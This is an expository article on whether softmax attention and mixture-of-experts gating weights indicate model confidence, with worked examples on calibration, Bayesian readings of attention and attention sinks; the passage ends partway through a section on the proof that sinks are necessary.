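# Whether softmax attention and gating weights are evidence of model confidence

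## How softmax weights are computed and used in attention and expert routing

Softmax is a function that turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. It appears throughout the transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. These models write text by predicting one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. A softmax at the end of the network gives the probability of each possible next token. Inside the network, units called attention heads use softmax shares to mix information from earlier tokens. Many large models also contain a router, a small network that uses these shares to pick which of several hundred sub-networks, called experts, will process a token.

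Softmax weights look like probabilities because they are positive and sum to one, and people interpret them in different ways. Some take a weight of 0.9 as a sign that the model is confident. Others take it as a measure of how much a token or an expert matters. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) calls each attention weight "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is" relative to the others, where a feature vector is the network's numerical description of one piece of the input. Still others treat a heavily weighted token as the cause of the output. A weight could support one of these claims without supporting the rest, and judging any of them requires knowing how the network computes and uses the weight.

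### The softmax function

Suppose a network has several options and gives each a raw score, or logit. Softmax exponentiates every score and divides by the total, so that the weight of option i is

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)).

For three options with scores 2, 1 and 0, softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The highest score always gets the largest weight, and no weight is exactly zero unless the option's score is minus infinity.

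The name "softmax" comes from Bridle (1989), *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*. Bridle worked on classifiers, networks that sort inputs such as speech sounds into classes, and wanted their outputs to have the mathematical form of class probabilities. Softmax was a smooth version of "winner-take-all", which picks the maximum. Bridle meant it for the last layer of a network, where every training example comes with a correct class, but attention heads and routers use the same formula where no correct class exists.

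Entropy, H = −Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ, measures how spread out a set of weights is. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The weights above have an entropy of 0.83 nats. Three equal weights would have the maximum entropy, ln 3 or 1.10 nats. One weight of 1 and two of 0 would have zero entropy, so low entropy means that one option has nearly all the weight.

Adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. *AutoTool* (2025), a paper on how language models select tools, proves the converse, that two lists of scores give identical weights only if they differ by a constant. Someone who sees only the weights can therefore work out the gaps between the scores, since sᵢ − sⱼ = ln(wᵢ/wⱼ), but not their overall level. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 produce weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and so do scores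 of −98, −99 and −100. If a score measures how well an option matches some requirement, a weight of 0.665 may belong to an excellent match or to a poor one whose alternatives are worse.

An option's weight also depends on the other options' scores. Adding a fourth option with a score of 2 to the original three lowers the first option's weight from 0.665 to 0.400, although its own score has not changed. The weights must also sum to 1 even when nothing matches, and trained models often assign that weight to the first token, known as the attention sink.

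Doubling the scores, unlike shifting them, changes the weights a lot. Doubling scores of 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 gives weights of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the entropy falls to 0.44 nats. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) defines softmax with a temperature, which divides every score before exponentiation. The distribution is peaked at low temperatures and nearly even at high ones. Doubling the scores is the same as setting the temperature to one half.

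| Scores | Weights | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.83 |
| 12, 11, 10 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.83 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.44 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 | 1.02 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.10 |

The ranking of the options is the same in the first four rows. Some of these distributions are sharper than others because the gaps between their scores are larger, and in a trained network the size of those gaps depends on the learned parameters. Nothing in the softmax formula makes a sharper distribution more reliable.

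### One attention head, step by step

A transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. The vector starts as a description of the token itself, and each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back. At any depth, the vector is its starting value plus everything that earlier components have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that components have no other channel for passing information between layers and positions.

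Attention moves information from one token's vector into another's. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, set out the standard method. In a language model that generates text from left to right, a single attention head updates the current token's vector as follows.

1. The head multiplies the current token's vector by a learned matrix, which gives a query. It multiplies the vector of every available token, the current one included, by two other learned matrices, which gives each of those tokens a key and a value.
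2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up) and divides by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors. The result is that token's score. Tokens that come later in the text get a score of minus infinity, which shuts them out.
3. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights.
4. The head multiplies each value by its attention weight and adds up the products.
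5. A last learned matrix converts this sum into a vector of the right length, and the head adds that vector to the current token's residual stream.

With keys of length 64, as in the original transformer, √d is 8. Dividing dot products of 16, 8 and 0 by 8 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into attention weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the three values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with far fewer entries than real ones, their weighted sum is (0.755, 0.335). Later layers receive only this sum, not the weights or the separate values.

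Without the division by √d, the same dot products would give weights of about 0.9997, 0.0003 and almost nothing. Vaswani and colleagues added the division to help training. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so vectors with more entries tend to produce larger scores. The team suspected that large scores push softmax into a region where its gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust the network) become extremely small. A network trained without the division would learn different matrices, so its heads might not end up this sharp. Still, the constant directly affects the sharpness of every head, and it was chosen for reasons unrelated to certainty.

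The query and the keys determine the attention weights, while the value and output matrices determine what information the head moves. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are completely separable. Shrinking every value vector tenfold, for instance, would shrink the head's addition to the residual stream tenfold but leave the attention pattern unchanged. In deeper layers, an attention weight on a position is also not quite a weight on the word at that position, because earlier heads have already copied information between positions. The vector at the position of "bank" may hold a good deal of information about "river" three places before it.

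The original transformer ran eight heads in each attention layer, concatenated their outputs and multiplied the result by one matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to each head independently adding its own vector to the residual stream. A single head's attention pattern therefore describes one of many simultaneous additions, some of which may cancel others.

### One mixture-of-experts layer

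After attention, a transformer layer passes each token's vector through a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces this network with many smaller ones, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. The aim is to save computation, since the model uses only a small fraction of its parameters on each token. For example, the larger version of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 384 experts per layer and sends each token through 6 of them, plus one shared expert that always runs. It therefore uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters on each token.

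Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, gave the basic form. For an input vector x the output of the layer is

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + gₙEₙ(x),

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its gate weight. Most gate weights are zero, and an expert with a gate weight of zero need not run.

*Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, 2025), a master's thesis at Imperial College London, describes how the router computes the gate weights. The router first takes the dot product of the token's vector with a learned vector for each expert, which gives one score per expert. Softmax turns these scores into shares that add up to one. The router then keeps the k largest shares, sets the rest to zero, and rescales the ones it kept so that they again add up to one. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) describes a single linear step, like the dot products here,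 as the standard router in current open-weight models.

Suppose a layer has three experts with scores 2, 1 and 0, and uses the top two (k = 2). Softmax gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The layer drops the third expert and divides the other two weights by their sum, 0.910, to get gate weights of 0.731 and 0.269. It then adds 0.731 E₁(x) + 0.269 E₂(x) to the residual stream. Shazeer and colleagues selected the top k experts before applying softmax, which gives the same weights because the ratio between two softmax weights depends only on the difference between their scores. Other designs skip the rescaling or replace softmax with a different function.

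The first expert's gate weight rose from 0.665 to 0.731 here only because the layer threw a competitor away. The order of events matters as well. The router computes its scores from the token's vector before any expert has run, so a gate weight cannot reflect what the expert went on to produce for that token. An expert that misses the cut leaves no trace in the layer's output, however useful its answer might have been. (Attention has a similar gap, since the head computes its weights from the keys and not from the values.)

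Gate weights are shaped by training the router to spread weight across the experts, as well as by training it to make good predictions. Shazeer and colleagues found that their router drifted towards giving large weights to the same few experts every time. The imbalance reinforced itself, because those experts trained faster and the router then selected them even more. To counter this, they added a penalty to the training objective that pushes all experts towards an equal total gate weight over a batch of examples.

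### The softmax at the output

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, which often contains well over 100,000 tokens. Softmax turns these scores into next-token probabilities, and the model generates text from them.

The training loss is computed directly from these probabilities. At each position in the training text, the next token is known, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the vocabulary has three tokens, with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the text continues with the second, the loss is −ln 0.245, or 1.41. Bridle had already worked out that the slope of such a loss with respect to each score is the option's probability, minus one if the option is correct. In the example the slopes are 0.665, −0.755 and 0.090. A training step moves against the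 slope, so it pushes the second score up and the other two down, the first much more than the third. Training therefore corrects every score against a known right answer at every position in the text.

Ordinary training data has no labels for attention weights or gate weights. The text doesn't show which earlier token a head should have read from, or which expert should have handled a given token. Back-propagation, which traces the final loss back through the network, adjusts the matrices behind these weights based only on how a small change in them would alter the output loss and any balancing penalty. A head can therefore end up with any pattern that works with the rest of the network.

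A transformer computes many more attention distributions than output distributions. The largest model in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) has 94 layers with 64 query heads each, so it computes 6,016 attention distributions for every token it processes, but only one output distribution. Its routers, each of which picks 8 of 128 experts, add further distributions. Models without experts also compute thousands. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists an open model from late 2026 with 33 billion parameters and 52 layers of 56 query heads, which makes 2,912 attention distributions per token. A word therefore has no single attention weight, and any quoted weight comes from a particular layer and head or is an average over many.

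In some recent models, only part of the network uses softmax attention. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes Qwen3.5 as repeating three layers of Gated DeltaNet followed by one layer of full attention. Gated DeltaNet keeps a running summary of the text and computes no softmax over earlier tokens. In Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Raschka, 69 of the 93 layers use a related method. The other 24 apply softmax to at most 2,048 tokens, which a separate component selects beforehand. A full set of attention weights from such a model would miss most of the layers through which earlier text can affect the output.

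### Ablation

Ablation means disabling one part of a model, such as a head or an expert, and running the model again on the same input. The change in the model's output or accuracy measures that part's causal influence.

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) ablates an attention head by multiplying its output by zero at every token position, just before it is added to the residual stream, without changing any learned parameters. Later layers then compute from the altered stream, so the measurement includes the head's indirect effects as well as its direct ones.

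Setting an attention head's output to zero can disrupt the model beyond removing information. Later layers may never have received a zero from that head in training, and the unfamiliar input may do as much damage as the missing information. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call the loss of information "deletion" and the damage from a misleading replacement "spoofing". Common alternatives to zero are the component's average output and its output on another randomly drawn input. Li and Janson instead search for the constant that does the least harm. They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop, Mary gives an apple to someone, and the model has to supply "John". For the median component, the loss under their method was 11.1% of the loss under zeroing and 33.0% of the loss under averaging.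 By their reasoning, the extra loss under the other methods is all spoofing, so a study that zeroes components can greatly overstate how much the model relied on them.

A single attention weight is harder to ablate than a whole head because a head's weights must add up to one. If a researcher removes the top token from the example above, the other two keep weights of 0.245 and 0.090, and the head's output is missing two thirds of its weight. Rescaling the two to 0.731 and 0.269 restores the sum but nearly triples the influence of tokens the researcher meant to leave unchanged.

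## When a softmax weight is the probability of something

### Confidence, calibration and AUROC

A model's confidence in a claim is the probability it gives to that claim being true. The claim must be something that can be true or false, such as "the next word is Paris" or "this answer is correct", and a figure like 90% confidence is meaningless unless the claim is specified. A language model can express its confidence explicitly, by writing "I am 90% sure", or implicitly, through the probabilities that its output softmax gives to the possible next tokens.

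A model's confidence is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its claims are right. For example, about 80% of the answers to which a calibrated model gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. A single wrong or right answer cannot show whether a model is calibrated, because even a calibrated model gets about one in five of those answers wrong.

A signal can also rank answers well without being calibrated. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well it ranks them. It is the chance that the signal is higher for a random correct answer than for a random incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

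Suppose a model gets five of ten questions right, and gives a confidence of 0.99 to each right answer and 0.95 to each wrong one. Its AUROC is 1 because every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. But the model is overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.97 and an accuracy of 0.50. If a second model also gets five right but gives all ten answers a confidence of 0.50, it is calibrated on these questions and its AUROC is 0.5.

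AUROC depends only on the order of the values, so it also works for signals that are not probabilities, such as the length of an answer or the sharpness of an attention head. If experiments showed that sharp attention goes with correct answers, it would be a useful signal, but an attention weight of 0.9 would still not mean a 90% chance of being right.

### The argument for reading sharpness as confidence

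People who read sharp softmax weights as confidence rarely spell out their reasons. Written out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Softmax weights are positive and add up to one.
2. Numbers that are positive and add up to one are probabilities.
3. The probabilities inside a trained model express its degrees of belief.
4. So a model whose softmax weights pile up on one option is sure of itself.

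Two recent papers explicitly interpret low entropy in a router's weights as a sign of confidence. *GEMINUS* (Wan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-driving system and says that low routing entropy means "the scenario is distinct and the router is confident". *REMIND* (Wu, Shuai and Shen, 2026) describes a system that combines scans, clinical notes and laboratory values, and takes routing entropy below a threshold to indicate "confident routing".

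Nobody disputes the arithmetic in premise 1. Premise 2 is true only in the sense that any list of positive numbers that add up to one satisfies the axioms of probability. The shares of a household budget do too. If a family spends 66.5% of its income on rent, 24.5% on food and 9% on everything else, no one would say that it is 66.5% sure of rent. For a share to be a probability in the sense that confidence requires, it must belong to one of a set of possible outcomes, exactly one of which happens. For an attention head, that means completing the sentence "exactly one of the earlier tokens is the one that …", and it is often hard to see how.

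Treating probabilities as beliefs also requires a reason to expect them to be accurate, and training provides one for the output softmax. Suppose that in some context the text continues with a given token 70% of the time. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.7 and the rest to the only alternative, its average loss is 0.61 nats. A probability of 0.9 raises the loss to 0.76, and 0.5 raises it to 0.69. The loss is lowest when the probability matches the true frequency, so training pushes the output towards calibration. Attention weights have no labels to match, so they aren't penalized in this way for being too high.

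Even if the weights are well-calibrated probabilities of some event, a sharp distribution shows only that the model is sure about that event, which may have little to do with whether its answer is right.

*GEMINUS* is a useful test because its router is trained to predict something specific, the type of driving scene. The system has five specialised experts, for merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and traffic signs, plus a global expert trained on all the data. Wan and colleagues labelled the training scenes by type and trained the router on those labels with the same kind of loss as an output softmax. The router's weight for the overtaking expert is therefore the probability that the scene involves overtaking. When the entropy of the weights reaches half its maximum, the system uses the global expert instead.

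The router identified 91.35% of overtaking scenes in the validation data but only 2.87% of give-way scenes. Ideally, entropy would be high in the give-way scenes, since the router misclassified nearly all of them. But it was high enough for the global expert to take over in only 6.70% of them, compared with 6.29% of scenes overall. In another 91.15%, the entropy was below the threshold and the router sent the scene to the specialist for a different situation, most often overtaking.

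This does not prove that the router is badly calibrated. Give-way scenes make up only 3.2% of the dataset, and the car's single front camera cannot show a vehicle approaching from behind. If nearly all the scenes that look a certain way are overtaking scenes, a high probability of overtaking is correct on average, even though it is wrong for almost every give-way scene among them. The threshold is also fairly lax. Half the maximum entropy for five options is 0.80 nats, which is about the entropy of weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Still, the entropy seems useful, because the driving score was highest at this threshold and better than when the global expert always drove. But the entropy measures uncertainty about the type of scene, so a router could assign a probability near 1 to a red-light scene while the chosen expert plans to drive through the light.

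*REMIND* has no such labels. Its data don't specify which expert should handle which piece of a patient's data, so there is no correct routing whose probability a weight could give. It is also unclear which distribution would express the router's confidence. The router computes one score for every pair of input token and expert, and *REMIND* applies softmax to these scores in three ways: across tokens, to decide what each expert reads; across experts, to combine their outputs; and across all pairs at once, to compute the entropy. Suppose there are two tokens and two experts, and each token scores 5 with its own expert and 0 with the other. Softmax across experts gives each token a weight of 0.993 on its own expert, with an entropy of 0.04 nats. The entropy over all four pairs is 0.73 nats, because the two good matches split the total weight. Adding more tokens with equally clear matches raises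 this entropy further, although no individual assignment becomes less clear.

### Attention weights that are the output

In some networks the attention weights are themselves the output, so it is clear what each weight is the probability of. *Pointer Networks* (Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly, 2015) describes a network that answers by selecting items from its own input. Given the coordinates of a set of points, for example, it has to list the ones that form the outer boundary. At each step it scores every input point and applies softmax, and the weight on point 7 is the probability that point 7 comes next in the list. The training data contains the correct list, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the weight on the correct point, so training penalises the network for putting a weight of 0.9 on a wrong point.

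A copy network adds the option of producing a word that the input does not contain. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, used this design to summarise news articles. At each step their model computes a probability p of generating a word from its vocabulary, and copies a word from the article with the remaining probability. The probability of a particular word is

P(word) = p × P_vocab(word) + (1 − p) × (sum of the attention weights on that word in the article).

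Suppose p is 0.4, the vocabulary softmax gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.05, and the article contains "Berlin" twice, with attention weights of 0.5 and 0.2. The probability that the next word is "Berlin" is then 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.44.

The copying term contains only the sum of the two weights. Weights of 0.2 and 0.5, or 0.35 and 0.35, would give the same 0.7, so this term offers no evidence about which "Berlin" the network should have looked at. The same weights also mix the information from which the model generates vocabulary words, and See and colleagues added a penalty for returning to the same places. The model learns only to predict the next word of a human-written summary, so if the article names the wrong city, an excellent copy network will copy it with high probability.

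### The gate as a prior over experts

The original mixture of experts had a well-defined event too. Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, started from a story about how the data arise. For each input, a gating network picks one expert at random, with the softmax weights as the odds, and the chosen expert produces the target with some Gaussian noise. The probability of a target y is then

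p(y) = g₁p₁(y) + g₂p₂(y) + … + gₙpₙ(y),

where pᵢ(y) is the likelihood of the target under expert i. In this story the gate weight gᵢ is a prior, the probability that expert i will produce the target, before anyone has seen the target.

Once the target is known, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior. Suppose two experts have gates of 0.7 and 0.3, and the target has a likelihood of 0.1 under the first and 0.6 under the second. The products are 0.07 and 0.18, which add up to 0.25, so the first expert's posterior is 0.07/0.25, or 0.28, and the second's is 0.72. The second expert has the higher posterior despite its smaller gate because the target is six times as likely under it.

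Jacobs and colleagues trained the whole system to maximise the likelihood of the targets, which constrains the gate's weights. The slope of the loss with respect to each gate score is the prior minus the posterior. In the example, it is 0.7 − 0.28 = 0.42 for the first expert and −0.42 for the second, so a training step lowers the first score and raises the second. The slope for an output softmax has the same form, with the known correct answer in place of the posterior. Over many similar inputs, the gate's weights settle at the average posterior.

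Even so, no one observes which expert produced a target, and sometimes the data do not determine it. If both experts give the target a likelihood of 0.6, the posterior equals the prior, 0.7 and 0.3, and the slope is zero. Two identical experts could have gates of 0.99 and 0.01 or of 0.5 and 0.5, and the system would predict equally well, so the sharpness of the gate would be meaningless. A high gate also does not imply a good prediction, since the favoured expert may predict poorly where all the others predict worse.

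Whether a gate weight is a probability depends heavily on the training objective. Jacobs and colleagues contrasted their objective with an error on the blended output, the squared distance between the target and g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + …. Under that error, each expert learns to correct the error left by the others, and no single expert needs to predict the target. A gate weight is then a mixing proportion rather than the probability that one expert is responsible. Modern mixture-of-experts layers also add up the experts' vectors, so their gate weights do not have the probabilistic meaning they had in the 1991 model.

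### Attention as a posterior over keys

Under the right assumptions, the weights in standard attention are also exact posterior probabilities. *Improving Transformers with Probabilistic Attention Keys* (2021) gives a version of the derivation, and *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) works it out in detail.

Imagine that each query comes from one of the keys. Some process picks a key kᵢ and adds Gaussian noise with variance σ² to each of its entries, and the result is the query q. The likelihood of q under key i is proportional to

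exp(−|q − kᵢ|² / 2σ²),

so keys close to the query are more plausible sources. Expanding the squared distance gives

|q − kᵢ|² = |q|² + |kᵢ|² − 2 q·kᵢ.

The term |q|² is the same for every key and cancels when Bayes' rule divides by the total. If all the keys have equal length, |kᵢ|² cancels as well. If all of them were equally likely to begin with, so do the priors. What remains is

P(key i produced q) = exp(q·kᵢ/σ²) / (exp(q·k₁/σ²) + … + exp(q·kₙ/σ²)).

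Setting σ² to √d turns this into the formula for scaled dot-product attention. With d = 64 the variance is 8, and dot products of 16, 8 and 0 give posteriors of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

Trained keys can have different lengths, and the attention weights can then differ from the posteriors. Suppose the squared lengths of the three keys are 32, 16 and 16. The Gaussian model subtracts |kᵢ|²/2σ² from each score. This term is 2 for the first key and 1 for the others, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0, 0 and −1. With equal priors, the posteriors are now 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The attention head still computes weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, giving the first key much more weight than the second even though the two are equally probable under the Gaussian model.

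Chedid restores the match by choosing a different prior that favours long keys by the amount needed, which in the example gives 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212. This works for any finite set of keys, so every possible head, even one with random, untrained matrices, computes a posterior under some prior. The result is therefore general but rather weak as evidence about trained models, because it doesn't show how well a particular head's weights track anything. *Attention Implements the Fisher Geometry of Exponential Families* develops the theory for other distributions. Its exact theorems cover only finite sets of discrete hidden classes, and it offers testable rather than universal predictions for larger trained transformers.

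A transformer also has no process that makes a query by picking a key and adding noise to it, so "key i produced this query" describes nothing that happens in the network or in the text. By contrast, the correct point in a pointer network is a fact about the data. Some cases do have a more natural event. In Chedid's example, a scientist puts a sample in the refrigerator because "it" needed cooling, and the event could be that "it" refers to the sample. But a head's weights are probabilities of that event only if they track it, and someone has to check whether they do.

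Even if a head's attention weights are the probabilities that each position is the right source, being sure of the source is different from being sure of the answer. If a model reads a passage that wrongly calls Sydney the capital of Australia, a head may correctly put nearly all its weight on "Sydney" as the place to look, and the answer will be wrong. If two passages both give Canberra, a head may split its weight evenly between them, which is the most uncertainty possible between two sources, even though there is no uncertainty about the answer.

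Chedid makes the same point with numbers, using two hypotheses about the context. The first has a probability of 0.95 and gives some next token a probability of 0.70, while the second gives it 0.69. The average of the two predictions, weighted by the probability of each hypothesis, is 0.6995. Although the first hypothesis is nearly certain, there is still about a 30% chance that the token will not come next. An even split between the hypotheses would have lowered the prediction by less than half a percentage point.

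### Averaging values and betting on one token

Bayesian reasoning about an unknown source would make a separate prediction for each possible source and then average the predictions. Attention instead averages the value vectors first, and the later layers make one prediction from the average. *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention* (Deng et al., 2018) distinguishes this ordinary "soft" attention from methods that treat the choice of token as an unobserved variable. One such method, "hard" attention, draws a single token at random during training, using the attention weights as probabilities.

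Averaging the values before the later layers can give a different result from averaging the outputs afterwards, because those layers are not linear. Suppose a head attends to two tokens with weights 0.9 and 0.1 and values 2 and −28, and the later layers turn a number v into the probability of answering "yes" by the formula 1/(1 + exp(−v)). The first token alone would give "yes" a probability of 0.88, and the second almost zero. Choosing one token at random, with the weights as probabilities, therefore gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 × 0.88, or about 0.79. Soft attention averages the values first, 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−28) = −1, so the probability of "yes" is only 0.27, even though the token with most of the weight favours "yes".

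This could not have happened under the betting scheme. A source with a probability of 0.1 can shift the final prediction by at most 0.1, because its own prediction must lie between zero and one. Soft attention has no such limit, because a value vector can be as large as training makes it. So an attention weight in a standard transformer does not act as the probability of a source, even if someone has derived it as one.

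Chedid points out that averaging and betting give the same result when each value is already a probability distribution over the next token and nothing nonlinear follows. The copying part of a copy network is an example. Its "value" at each position assigns probability one to the word there, and the weighted sum of those values is the copying distribution.

A network can also learn attention weights that are probabilities, if the training objective treats them that way. Deng and colleagues trained models to maximize the likelihood obtained by summing over all possible choices of token, much as Jacobs and colleagues had summed over experts, and found that this could beat soft attention. They also developed variational attention, an approximation that takes less compute, in which a second network learns to infer the choice. It clearly outperformed both soft and hard attention. The weights in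 such models are probabilities of an alignment, such as which source word a translated word corresponds to. Transformers combine soft attention with ordinary next-token training, which doesn't require the weights to be probabilities of anything.

### Where small transformers keep their uncertainty

Training could still produce attention weights that happen to track a model's uncertainty. This is hard to check in natural text because nobody knows how uncertain an ideal reader should be at each word. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Aggarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) therefore trained small transformers on "Bayesian wind tunnels", their term for artificial tasks where Bayes' rule gives the exact answer.

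In one task, each sequence uses a new secret code that assigns each of 20 symbols a unique replacement from the same set. The model sees symbols paired with their replacements and has to predict the next replacement. After 16 pairs, four replacements remain, each with a probability of one quarter, so the correct entropy is 2 bits. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, far too many to memorise. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters matched the correct entropy to within 0.003 bits on average, or 0.007 in the paper's comparison of architectures. A network of similar size without attention was off by 1.85 bits. Different distributions can have the same entropy, but Aggarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions and found them close. The transformer's output probabilities are therefore very well calibrated about a real event, the identity of the next replacement.

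They then looked for where the network represents that uncertainty. In their account, the residual stream holds the current belief, the feed-forward networks do most of the updating, and attention retrieves the information each update needs. The most telling evidence comes from comparing the model after 100,000 and 150,000 training steps. Its calibration improved between those points, mainly late in the sequences, where few replacements remained, but its attention weights hardly changed. The outputs of the attention heads did change. Outputs for low-uncertainty cases had been bunched together, and they spread out along a smooth curve ordered by entropy. The evidence for the role of the feed-forward networks is harder to use, because the caption of the relevant figure describes both negative and positive changes as improvements.

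Attention can still be related to uncertainty when attention maps are stable. A head can react to each new sequence in the same way at both moments and still be sharper when fewer possibilities remain. Aggarwal and colleagues found that attention in the deeper layers concentrates on the options that the evidence has not yet ruled out. Their follow-up, *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025), describes the attention weights in these small tasks as closely matching the correct posteriors, with a divergence of about 0.05 bits. This is probably the best evidence from any transformer that attention weights reflect confidence, though it comes from tasks whose possible answers correspond neatly to tokens in the input.

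The match looks much less dependable in larger models. Agarwal and colleagues examined six families of language models, including Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek. In all six, the value vectors in the last layer lined up mainly along one axis, and the position on that axis correlated strongly with the entropy of the next-token prediction. But how much attention sharpened from layer to layer depended on the architecture. Attention entropy fell by about 86% from the first layer to the last in a model with standard attention, but only by about 5% in a DeepSeek model that compresses its keys and values. This difference probably doesn't mean that the first model grows sure of its answers and the second does not.

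The axis may reflect the model's uncertainty without doing much to drive its behaviour. When Agarwal and colleagues removed it from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, the local ordering by uncertainty disappeared, but the model's Bayesian-like behaviour did not worsen in proportion. They conclude that the model represents uncertainty in many places.

*Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025), a commentary by another author, accepts the wind-tunnel results as striking but notes that they concern what a trained network with fixed parameters computes as it reads a sequence. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025), a companion paper to the wind-tunnel study, examines training instead. It compares attention weights to the "responsibilities" used in fitting mixture models. During training, a token with a large weight gets a correspondingly large adjustment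 to its value vector, so the weight is a share of the correction and, again, not the probability that an answer is right.

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, tested a related idea on 45 even smaller models, with about 4,000 parameters each. They noted that earlier studies of this kind had analysed cases from the training set and had not always checked their findings by intervening on the network. In their task, a hidden cause takes one of two values, and each of two visible symbols matches it with a probability of, say, 0.8. Seeing one symbol makes the value it matches 80% likely. A second symbol raises this to 94% if it agrees with the first and lowers it to 50% if it disagrees.

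The models extended this reasoning fairly well to combinations that were not in their training data. Mohammadpour and Franke found the belief about the cause in the residual stream, after attention had combined the symbols, and a later normalisation step turned it into an approximate posterior. Altering these internal representations changed the predictions as Bayes' rule requires. The task also shows why such a belief is hard to read from attention weights. A head that gives the two symbols equal weight has the same attention entropy whether they agree or disagree, but the correct confidence is 94% when they agree and 50% when they disagree. The two cases differ in the values that the head adds up.

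Even small models do not always match exact Bayesian inference. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) asked transformers to work out which kind of rule had produced a sequence. When the rule involved adding a constant, the average error was 0.12 bits for a model that saw ordinary integers, but 1.28 bits with symbols whose meaning changed from one sequence to the next. A model over a hundred times larger also failed with the changing symbols. Frontier language models were roughly Bayesian on such tasks, with a calibration error about 55 times that of the purpose-trained transformer. Dalal and colleagues consider that figure rough because they could see only the five most likely tokens at each step and took few samples.

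## What else determines how concentrated attention is

In the small transformers trained on Bayesian tasks, attention in the deeper layers narrowed as the evidence ruled out options. But attention in a large language model can be sharp or flat for reasons unrelated to evidence. The weights must sum to one even when a head's output isn't needed, a longer text divides that total among more tokens, and the size of the scores before softmax depends on learned parameters.

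### Heads with nothing to add

When none of the earlier tokens is useful to a head, nearly all of its weight tends to go to the attention sink, usually the first token. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured how common this is. They gave models 64-token texts, averaged each head's weight on the first token over all positions, and counted the head as having a sink if the average was above 0.3. By this measure, 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B and 77% of those in the older GPT-2 XL have a sink.

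The first token does not have to be meaningful to act as a sink. On sequences of randomly drawn tokens, 91% of the heads in Llama 3 8B still had a sink. On a single token repeated 64 times, none did, because every position then has the same internal vector as the first and no position stands out. If sharp attention meant confidence, one would expect nearly the reverse, since the next token is unpredictable in a random sequence and easy to predict in a repeated one.

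The usual explanation is that the sink lets a head do nothing (a "no-op"). The first token's value vector is typically close to zero, so a head that gives it all the weight adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Gu and colleagues tested this on models of about 60 million parameters by giving every head an extra learned key whose value they fixed at zero. The sink moved to the extra key in 73% of heads and disappeared from the first token, and the models predicted text as well as before. When they instead fixed the extra value at a large vector, so that attending to it had a large effect, the sink moved back to the first token.

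### The proof that some tasks require a sink

Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that softmax attention must form a sink to perform some tasks. The proof uses a task modeled on attention heads that researchers had already found in real models. One head in Gemma 7B, for example, responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-text token. Another, in Llama 2 7B, is active on computer code but not on encyclopedia text.

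Each input in the proof starts with a beginning-of-text token and contains one trigger token at a random later position. Every token vector has a marker for its type, and all except the first also contain random numbers as content. The model has to output the average of all the token vectors so far, except the first, at the trigger and zero at every other position.

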